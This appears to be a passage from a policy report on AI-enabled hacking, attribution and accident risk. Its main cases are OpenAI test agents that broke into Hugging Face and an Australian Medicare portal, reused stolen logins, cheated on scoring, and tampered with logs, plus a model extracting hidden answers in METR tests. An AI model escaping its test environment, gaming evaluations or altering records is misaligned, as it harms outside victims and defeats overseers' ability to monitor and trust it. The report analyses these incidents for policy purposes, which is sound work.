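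Their simplest example is a border wall. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because the attacker can go round it, but one twice as long may stop the attack altogether. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

Software flaws work in a similar way. Suppose a program contains N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them while the defender finds D. If the two searches are unrelated, the defender will also have found a fraction D/N of the attacker's flaws and repaired them. The attacker is left with

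A × (1 − D/N)

An attacker can exploit "zero-days", flaws that it knows about and the defender doesn't. If a piece of software has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 10, the attacker will have 9 zero-days on average. If each finds 50, it will have 25. If each finds 90, it will have 9 again, and if each finds all 100, it will have none. Better tools therefore help the attacker until both sides can find half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

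This also explains a disagreement about whether defenders should search for flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaws as a defender, so repairing them makes little difference. In the model, his argument holds when each side finds 10 of 100 flaws but fails when each finds 90.

The formula treats a flaw as gone as soon as the defender finds it, but in practice somebody has to write a patch and every user has to install it. Publishing the patch also shows attackers where to look. The table shows Garfinkel and Dafoe's model with this delay added, assuming that attackers can exploit every published flaw that a user hasn't yet patched.

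| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if users install every repair at once | Usable flaws if 10% of repairs are still waiting | Usable flaws if half of repairs are still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| **50** | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| **90** | 9 | 18 | 54 |
| **100** | 0 | 10 | 50 |

When attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws, a user who installs patches promptly eventually benefits, but a hospital that always has half its patches still to install ends up much worse off, even though the defenders have found every flaw.

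The result also depends on developers not adding flaws faster than defenders can remove them. If AI writes large amounts of careless code, the number of flaws could keep growing, and defenders might never reach the favourable end of the table. But automated tools may also lead both sides to find the same flaws, which helps the defender because fewer of the attacker's discoveries stay secret. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-term effect of automation is ambiguous, and their formula doesn't show where on the curve real software is.

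Some contests never turn in the defender's favour, however large they grow. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through. That is one missile in an attack by four and 100 in an attack by 400, although the ratio of missiles to interceptors is the same. The defender gains from scale only if it can eventually cover every route of attack. This may be possible in software, where the number of flaws is finite, but interceptors would get in each other's way long before they covered every approach to the ship.

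### The adaptation period

If defenders get a capability before most attackers do, they can use the interval to prepare. Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. This report uses the term "adaptation period" for the time from a dangerous capability's first appearance until it reaches many actors.

Toner starts from the falling cost of reaching any given level of AI performance. To control the most advanced models, a government can watch a few enormous data centres, but to keep a particular hacking skill away from criminals, it has to watch more and smaller computers every year. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to worry about anyone with a large plot of land. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective, so she would use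 them to gain time to build defences.

She suggests that developers could lengthen the period by delaying the wide release of a capability, or researchers could do so by predicting it earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Earlier prediction helps because defenders otherwise lose part of the period recognising the danger. Suppose a rival publishes an equivalent model six months after the first one appears, and testing the first model and organising defenders takes two months. Four months remain for repairs. If a faster rival needs only three months, one month remains, so halving the lag cuts the time for repairs by three quarters.

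One such follower is enough to end the period for everybody. If several developers can match the leader and each decides for itself when to publish, the period ends when the least cautious one publishes, as in the unilateralist's curse. It could also end without a follower if somebody finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner mentions this possibility and doesn't claim that adaptation will always succeed. If several new threats arrive within a few years, she does not "particularly like our chances".

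In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent, and argue that limiting the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic because they think some technologies are much easier to use as weapons than to defend against. The two positions are compatible if the balance between attack and defence differs between hacking and biology.

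### Early access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, which was close to Toner's advice. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on an exploit-building test in August, so the lead on that test was about four months. The lead may have been longer for hacking in general.

Four months is useful to a company that can fix its own product and send the fix to customers automatically. But if a software company takes six weeks to find and fix a flaw, and a hospital takes another three months to test and install the update, the hospital is still exposed when the equivalent open-weight model arrives. Toner's proposals include a large programme to teach operators of critical infrastructure about the new threats and help them rework their security, which seems very unlikely to be finished in four months.

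The relevant measure of what defenders repaired during their lead is the share of vulnerable machines that received the repairs before attackers had a comparable model. The length of the lead doesn't show this, and neither does the number of flaws defenders found, since the table above shows that a long list of discoveries can leave users who are slow to update worse off. Installing the repairs matters because attackers can use them to find ways into machines that lack them, as in Ament and colleagues' Firefox experiment, where GLM-5.3 turned published repairs into exploits.

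Choosing which defenders get access to the model is also difficult. A short list of large software companies protects the many people who use their products, but leaves out small firms and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared code. A longer list covers more software but gives more people the chance to leak or misuse the model. If each organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one leak or misuse that year would be about 5 per cent with 50 organisations and 63 per cent with 1,000. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights private and monitoring how defenders use the model, but it can do neither once it has published the weights.

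### The case for openness

Anyone denied access to a restricted model has good reason to want an open-weight one. A hospital or a small country can run it on its own computers and search its own systems for flaws without sending secrets to a foreign company. It doesn't have to persuade Anthropic or OpenAI that it deserves access, and it keeps the model even if the developer changes its policy. Independent researchers can also examine the model itself.

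Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives this argument some support. Suppose publishing a model doubles the number of flaws that attackers and defenders each find. If each side goes from 45 to 90 flaws in 100, the attacker's zero-days (flaws the defender has not found) fall from about 25 to 9. But if each goes from 10 to 20, zero-days rise from 9 to 16. Openness could therefore help defenders of software that experts have already searched thoroughly, and harm those who rely on old or obscure programs. An older dispute about publishing source code, which also helps anyone looking for flaws, remains unsettled.

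Preventing access also imposes large burdens. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear non-proliferation required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium gave inspectors something physical to control. The spread of AI models would be harder to prevent because they are files that can be copied.

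These are good arguments against keeping a hacking capability secret forever. They are weaker against a delay of a few months, because defenders who get an open model on the same day as attackers have no time to install the fixes it helps them make. The case for a delay depends on defenders using the time. If the selected companies fix little while everyone else waits, the delay only means that most defenders start their repairs later.

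### Why biology is different

A software fix can be copied at almost no cost. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people, and a new disease can spread in the meantime. Toner lists preparations that include checks on orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many pathogens. Most of these would take years, so equal access to a model wouldn't let defenders act as quickly as attackers. The argument that openness helps both sides is therefore much weaker in biology than in software.

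Attackers still need materials and laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people overcome a lack of skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

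Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference is far from statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. During the study, people who had the models came to think the models had helped them less, while people who didn't have them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

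The trial had nine successes in total, too few to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The main comparison is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or making it 2.6 times as high. People with language models got further on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked stages. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

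The trial is good evidence that models from the middle of 2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. Toner had thought models were already good enough for people to foresee that danger clearly, partly because OpenAI described its own as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. The trial suggests that tests on a screen made the danger look closer than it was. But developers have since released much more capable models, and a real group might include a trained biologist or work for longer than eight weeks.

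The trial also could not measure how many people would try, because Hong and colleagues recruited the participants. Outside the laboratory, access to a model might lead people to attempt a task they would otherwise have thought impossible. If access made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and doubled the number of attempts, the expected number of successes would be 2.8 times as high.

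## Why it is hard to establish who caused a harm

Punishment can restrain people who have a dangerous capability, but only if investigators can identify who used it. Identifying that person is harder when an AI agent (a model that acts on computers by itself) does the damage. Investigators then have to establish which machine acted, which model controlled it, who directed the model and who is accountable for the harm.

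Several parties can be connected to the same harm. Suppose a fraudster takes over a dentist's computer, installs an American company's open-weight model on it and has the model steal from a bank. The dentist owns the computer, the company released the model and the fraudster gave the orders. The bank may also be accountable to its customers if it had left a known flaw unrepaired.

### How investigators work

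In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, and dispute the common idea that it is a technical problem investigators either solve or don't. Technical staff study how the intruders got in and what they left behind. Analysts combine this with other information, such as a diplomatic dispute or the kind of files stolen, to work out the operation's purpose. Political leaders then judge who was responsible and decide how to respond.

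Much of the evidence about who carried out a cyberattack comes from the intruders' habits and mistakes. They reuse servers and pieces of code, leave comments in their own language and work during office hours in their own time zone. They can also plant false clues. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea copied features of North Korean software, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

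Attackers' habits help less in identifying them if many attackers use the same AI model. Suppose investigators suspect five groups equally, and they find a quirk in the code that one group shows in 90 per cent of its attacks and the others in 5 per cent. The chance that this group is responsible rises from 20 to 82 per cent. But if all five groups use the same model to write their code, and the quirk comes from the model, the chance stays at 20 per cent. Investigators would have to rely more on payments, the choice of targets and the mistakes of the people involved. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer also has records of the account that used it, but nobody keeps such records when a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

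When files are stolen, analysts often reason from motive, asking who would want them. This reasoning can fail when an AI agent stole the files by going beyond its instructions, because the person who started the agent may not have wanted them or even known that the victim existed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. The table shows what each company knew at the time, based on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's August technical report.

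| Date | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| **27 June** | Nothing | Agents in the hacking test were misusing an internal server; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| **5 July** | Nothing | An unauthorised user had administrator-level control of the server; staff took it offline, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| **16 July** | An AI agent system had broken in, but the model was unknown | Hugging Face's public statement |
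| **17 July** | No more than before | No more than before; it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| **19 July** | No more than before | Agents were misbehaving on its own network, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| **20 July** | OpenAI had found login details that Hugging Face had already cancelled | Its own agents were probably responsible |

Hugging Face learned a great deal about the attack on it, but not who was behind it. Its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to the forensic summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). They traced the attack to an unrelated customer's rented cloud machine, which the agents had taken over.

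An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack that Hugging Face described on 16 July, with help from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face had wrongly guessed that the attacker might have used an open-weight model or tricked a commercial one into ignoring its safeguards. Outside investigators could hardly have recognised the internal model from its behaviour, because only a few OpenAI employees had used it.

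The companies made the connection by comparing their records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login details among its agents' files, and two matched login details that Hugging Face had cancelled while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. This might eventually have led it to the answer, but the name alone could have meant that the attacker had broken into OpenAI as well.

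It is much harder to say who directed the agents. OpenAI's staff started the test, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. The agents also used one another's discoveries. For example, one found 14 sets of login details and posted them where others could use them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two investigators from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining this behaviour.

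Hugging Face believed that the agents had broken in to steal the test answers, but the investigators' findings suggest a different motive. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating. A victim can therefore have a detailed record of an attack and still misunderstand its purpose. METR wants future investigations to also establish whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months.

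Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes its chief executive, Clement Delangue, as later saying he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI anyway, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. An American court convicted its author, Robert Morris, although he hadn't meant to cause damage. But Morris deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff thought they had confined their agents to a closed environment. OpenAI therefore looks more careless than criminal, and courts can deal with carelessness through civil claims.

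### The Medicare files

In the Australian case, the victim didn't know anything had happened. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw internal file names and unpublished aggregate statistics. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

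OpenAI discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search its old records. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents. The company took another four weeks to tell Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts".

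On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said the investigation would also look into why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

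OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia "might not have" discovered the breach without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He apologised and said it was better to inform victims with partial information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Australia set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether its laws suit harms of this kind.

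In both cases, the company that caused the harm held the most important evidence. OpenAI had a reason to disclose what it knew, because victims and governments might have punished it more severely for hiding it. But it also had an obvious reason to delay.

Outsiders can sometimes push a company to acknowledge its role in an incident. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective used the edit history of a neglected German wiki to reconstruct about 17,000 posts by AI agents. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it hadn't disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could reconstruct the posts because the wiki kept a public history, which a company's internal network doesn't.

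### An attacker with an account

A developer's records can be especially useful when somebody else is to blame. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at only a few important decisions.

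A victim of this campaign might have seen only a fast and skilful intruder on its own network. Anthropic could see the instructions and the accounts that sent them, so it could link attacks on organisations that had no contact with one another. It closed the accounts, warned victims and informed the authorities.

The records could show which accounts directed Claude, but connecting those accounts to a government takes other evidence. Anthropic published little of that evidence, and several security specialists complained that they couldn't check its conclusion. The company also had an interest in showing that its monitoring worked. The case is therefore strong evidence that a developer can detect misuse of its own model, but the public evidence that China was behind the misuse is weaker.

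### When punishment stops deterring

A threat deters an attacker only if the expected punishment is greater than the gain. If q is the chance of attribution, P the penalty and G the gain, the condition is

q × P > G.

Suppose an attacker gains 5 from an attack and the penalty for it is 10. If victims identify the attacker 80 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 8 and the attack isn't worthwhile. If they identify the attacker only 40 per cent of the time, the expected penalty falls to 4 and deterrence fails. Victims could restore deterrence by threatening a penalty above 12.5, but punishing the wrong party would then be a more serious mistake.

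Blaming the innocent weakens deterrence too. Suppose several states are under suspicion, and each has a 40 per cent chance of being punished even if it does nothing. If attacking raises this chance to 80 per cent, the attack adds only 4 to the expected penalty, which is again less than the gain. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, find that when one of several potential attackers becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it and the others become bolder. Frequent accidents with AI agents could have the same effect by drawing suspicion away from real attackers.

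Nobody chooses to have an accident, so a penalty can deter accidents only by giving developers a reason to take precautions. If better monitoring costs 3 and would prevent an incident that carries a penalty of 10, a developer that cares only about money will pay for the monitoring when the chance that the incident would be attributed to it is above 30 per cent.

But penalties can also discourage developers from reporting accidents. Suppose a developer pays 10 if it reports an incident, and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught if it stays silent. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the penalty for concealing an incident is above 50. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach without such a rule, so fines aren't the only reason to report, but a less exposed company might have kept quiet. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting.

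### How a test could look like an attack by a state

Schneier suggests that the Hugging Face attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Analysts associate several of the attack's features with governments, including its many stages, its persistence and its use of other people's computers to hide its origin.

Suppose a Chinese developer's agent escapes from a test and enters the network of an American power company during a dispute over Taiwan. The company finds an intruder that has copied passwords and studied its control systems. Analysts can't identify the model, so they ask who would benefit from being able to cut off the electricity, and they suspect the Chinese armed forces. The developer may not have noticed that its agent escaped. Even if the Chinese government investigates and truthfully says the intrusion was an accident, the US government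 has little reason to believe it, because a guilty government would say the same.

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face nine days after it began, and needed almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach. Such delays could matter a great deal in an international crisis, which can be as short as the 13-day Cuban missile crisis.

In a partial precedent from 1998, somebody broke into a series of Pentagon computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. The United States didn't retaliate against Iraq for the intrusions, which is a reason for some optimism. Hugging Face also accused nobody, and admitted that it didn't know who was responsible. A mistaken accusation would be more dangerous if an intrusion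 had already caused deaths, or if a government had automated part of its response.

### When a state is responsible for a company

Under international law, a state isn't normally responsible for what private people or companies do. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Courts often treat these articles as a statement of existing law, although they aren't a treaty.

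A state is responsible for its own agencies, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It is also responsible for private conduct that it ordered, directed or controlled, or later adopted as its own. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operations. Money, weapons and training weren't enough to make the United States responsible for everything the rebels did.

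These rules can treat identical accidents differently. A government would probably be responsible if its own laboratory's agent broke into a foreign hospital, even if nobody had ordered the attack, but probably not if a private company's agent did the same. No public evidence shows that the US government directed OpenAI's test, so Australia would have little basis for holding the United States responsible for the Medicare breach. Governments' growing involvement with AI developers could make this distinction less clear, but funding a company or reviewing its models falls well short of effective control.

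A state can also break the law through inaction. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm foreign states. Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to cyberattacks. The knowledge requirement is also a serious obstacle, because a government can't knowingly allow a breach that the company itself hasn't found.

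International law lets an injured state take limited countermeasures, which would otherwise be illegal, against the state responsible for the harm. If the injured state blames the wrong state, its countermeasures may be illegal, even if it made the mistake in good faith.

### Many hands

Even when everybody knows which organisation caused a harm, it can be hard to say who inside it was responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, each can point to somebody else who could have stopped it.

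One group at OpenAI trained the research model to be highly persistent, and others tested it without the usual safeguards. On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. After the second alert, the incident response leaders didn't know that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. People outside OpenAI also contributed, since some users had left their login details in public and the agents exploited flaws in other companies' software.

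Making the whole company liable avoids the search for one guilty employee. This would work fairly well for OpenAI, which owned the models, ran the test and controlled the network. It is harder when one firm builds a model, another turns it into an agent, a third supplies the servers and a fourth uses it. Suppose an accident would cost 100, any of the four could prevent it by spending 40, and a court would divide the damages equally. Each firm would save only 25 by preventing the accident, so none would pay 40, although the four together would gain from it. The firms would need a contract or a rule that settles in advance who has to take the precaution, because better investigators wouldn't solve this problem.

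### Identifiers and activity records

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues consider giving agents identifiers and keeping records of what they do. An identifier would work somewhat like a car's number plate. The agent would present it when it contacted a website, and the website would store it with the date and time. If something went wrong, an investigator could ask whoever issued the identifier which person or company was using the agent. Websites could also refuse or restrict agents without an identifier.

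Identifiers would be most useful for agents whose owners want to follow the rules, such as a shopping agent that orders the wrong goods. A criminal could remove the identifier or steal someone else's. OpenAI's agents weren't supposed to have free access to the internet, and once they got it, they used strangers' login details. If agents can steal identifiers too, investigators might even blame an innocent person.

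Activity records would have helped more in the 2026 cases, provided they showed which agent did what. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for an internal server, so the login alone couldn't distinguish them. Its agents also tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt, so a developer has to store records where agents can't alter them.

Somebody also has to read the records, and those of the Medicare breach sat unread in OpenAI's files for almost eight weeks. By October, the company was spending more than 500,000 dollars a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it had notified more than 100 organisations. Few smaller developers could afford such a search. Detailed records of what agents do would also expose users' medical questions, business plans and other private information, so a law requiring them would have to limit who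 could see them and how long developers kept them.

### Knowing and saying

Many specialists think attribution is less of a problem than it used to be. Governments and security companies have followed some hacking groups for years and know their habits well. The United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures within a month. AI can also speed up investigations. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse its logs in hours instead of days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

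This progress helps with some questions more than others. AI can reconstruct an intruder's actions much faster than people can, yet Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents had broken in. Years of experience with a hacking group also help little against an agent that has never attacked anyone before and may never do so again.

Rid and Buchanan argue that "attribution is what states make of it". A government's confidence about who was responsible depends partly on how much effort it puts into investigating, and that effort depends on what is at stake. A government may also know who was responsible and keep quiet to protect its spies or to avoid having to retaliate. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia's military for the destructive NotPetya attack about eight months after it happened. Outsiders can't tell from such a delay how much was due to uncertainty and how much to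 diplomacy.

Politics also affected the Medicare disclosure, even though OpenAI had already admitted responsibility. Australian government documents show that officials worried the company might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

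## Why no single party controls the outcome

Knowing who caused a harm is of limited use if they couldn't have foreseen it or couldn't have prevented it alone. Both problems are common with new technologies, and competition makes them worse.

### Learning too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Writers on technology now call this Collingridge's dilemma.

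*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are well known, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

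Collingridge advised choosing options whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. He thinks consequences can be predicted to varying degrees, and would ensure that at least some of the options under development are easy to correct. Even a little foresight is enough to recognize that nobody can correct a decision to release an AI model's weights.

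Models keep outgrowing the tests that are supposed to show what to expect from them. METR, the research organisation that helped to investigate OpenAI's agents, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

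METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, partly because only five of the 228 tasks in the collection were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR still judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, but it relied partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied.

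In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported METR's next set of results, which used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the best models can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length, called the time horizon, doubles every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, models would be able to do a new set of tasks ten times as long within about a year. The models did worse at work that needs judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked them to design new tests, its staff found none of the designs useful. A long time horizon may therefore exaggerate what a model can do on its own.

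Governments usually know even less than the testers. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that developers understand their models better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch a government unprepared. Anthropic's case shows how large this gap can be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had not released the models behind this acceleration, which it had finished training between July and October. Trump's June order asks some companies for a review before release, but that review would come late for a model that its developer has already used for months.

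The public learned this much only because Anthropic invited METR in. The company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. His reason for the secrecy is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up progress would make the race more dangerous. But it means that competition also delays the knowledge governments would need to ease the race.

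### Accidents nobody planned

Better knowledge of each model wouldn't prevent every failure, because some come from how the parts of a system interact. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will occasionally fail badly even if every part is well made. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't intend and the operators can't see. They are also tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Systems with only one of these properties are easier to keep safe. Mistakes in a complex organization like a university spread slowly enough to repair, and engineers can see fairly well how a tightly coupled structure like a dam might fail.

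Perrow started from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the pumps' valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened to release pressure, as designed, but stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Other readings led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. A well-run plant could have survived any one of these faults alone.

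The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of systems. Ten systems can form 45 pairs, and 100 systems can form 4,950. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of interacting dangerously, the chance of at least one dangerous pair is less than half a per cent with ten systems and about 39 per cent with 100. OpenAI could at least have tested how its own agents would use each other's discoveries before those agents attacked Hugging Face, but an army can't run such a test when one system in each pair belongs to its enemy.

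Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, applied this kind of reasoning to rival militaries in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report published by the Washington think tank CNAS. He accepts that the United States has reasons to seek better technology than its opponents, but argues that superiority isn't the same as security. Deterring attacks does nothing to prevent accidents, and new technologies soon reach other countries, which may spend less on safety. He therefore expects the American military to lose control of what it creates "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways", and says that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. His forecast is based on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, so we can't use it to estimate how often or how badly AI systems will fail.

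### The flash crash

Financial markets provide a well-documented case of automated systems reacting to each other. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The two federal market regulators published their reconstruction of the episode as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling, an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. It used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts. These firms avoid holding large positions, so from about 2:41 they started to sell too, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but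 together ended up with only about 200 more than before.

The first company's program measured trading volume and couldn't distinguish new buyers from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, so it sold faster as real buyers were disappearing. If repeated trading raises volume from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, a program set to sell 9 per cent of volume increases its sales from 900 to 4,500 a minute.

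At 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. That was long enough for buyers to return, and the price began to rise. The disruption had already spread to individual shares, because many firms' systems had paused when prices moved too far. Some shares sold for a cent and others for 100,000 dollars. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

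The cause of the 2010 flash crash is still in dispute. The futures exchange rejected the idea that one large sale was to blame, and American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Whoever started the fall, it would not have spread without other firms' programs, each of which followed a rule that made sense for its owner.

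Paul Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war". Suppose one state's software detects somebody probing its radar network and scans the computers that seem responsible. The other state's software registers the scan as an attack and cuts the connection. The first state's system then loses contact with a missile-warning sensor, which its rules treat as a sign that a strike has begun. Each step is defensive, and the whole exchange might take seconds.

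No one can halt two armies at once the way a stock exchange can halt all trading, and a side that pauses alone may be helpless if the attack is real. Nor can anyone undo the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel trades. Armies also deceive each other and keep secret the rules that a rival would need to know to avoid setting off a response. On the other hand, ships and troops move slowly, and most orders still pass through people who can refuse them. The comparison with the flash crash is therefore closest for cyber operations and electronic warfare, and much weaker for an invasion.

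### Handing decisions to machines

People would have more chance to interrupt such a sequence if they made the decisions themselves, but competition gives states reasons to hand those decisions to machines. Bob Work expected the United States to adopt machine-speed weapons only after its adversaries had. If every state did the same and could see what the others were doing, none would go first. However, a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one with a human pilot, and a software update can turn one into the other. Each side therefore has to guess, and may decide it is safer to assume that its rivals' weapons are already autonomous.

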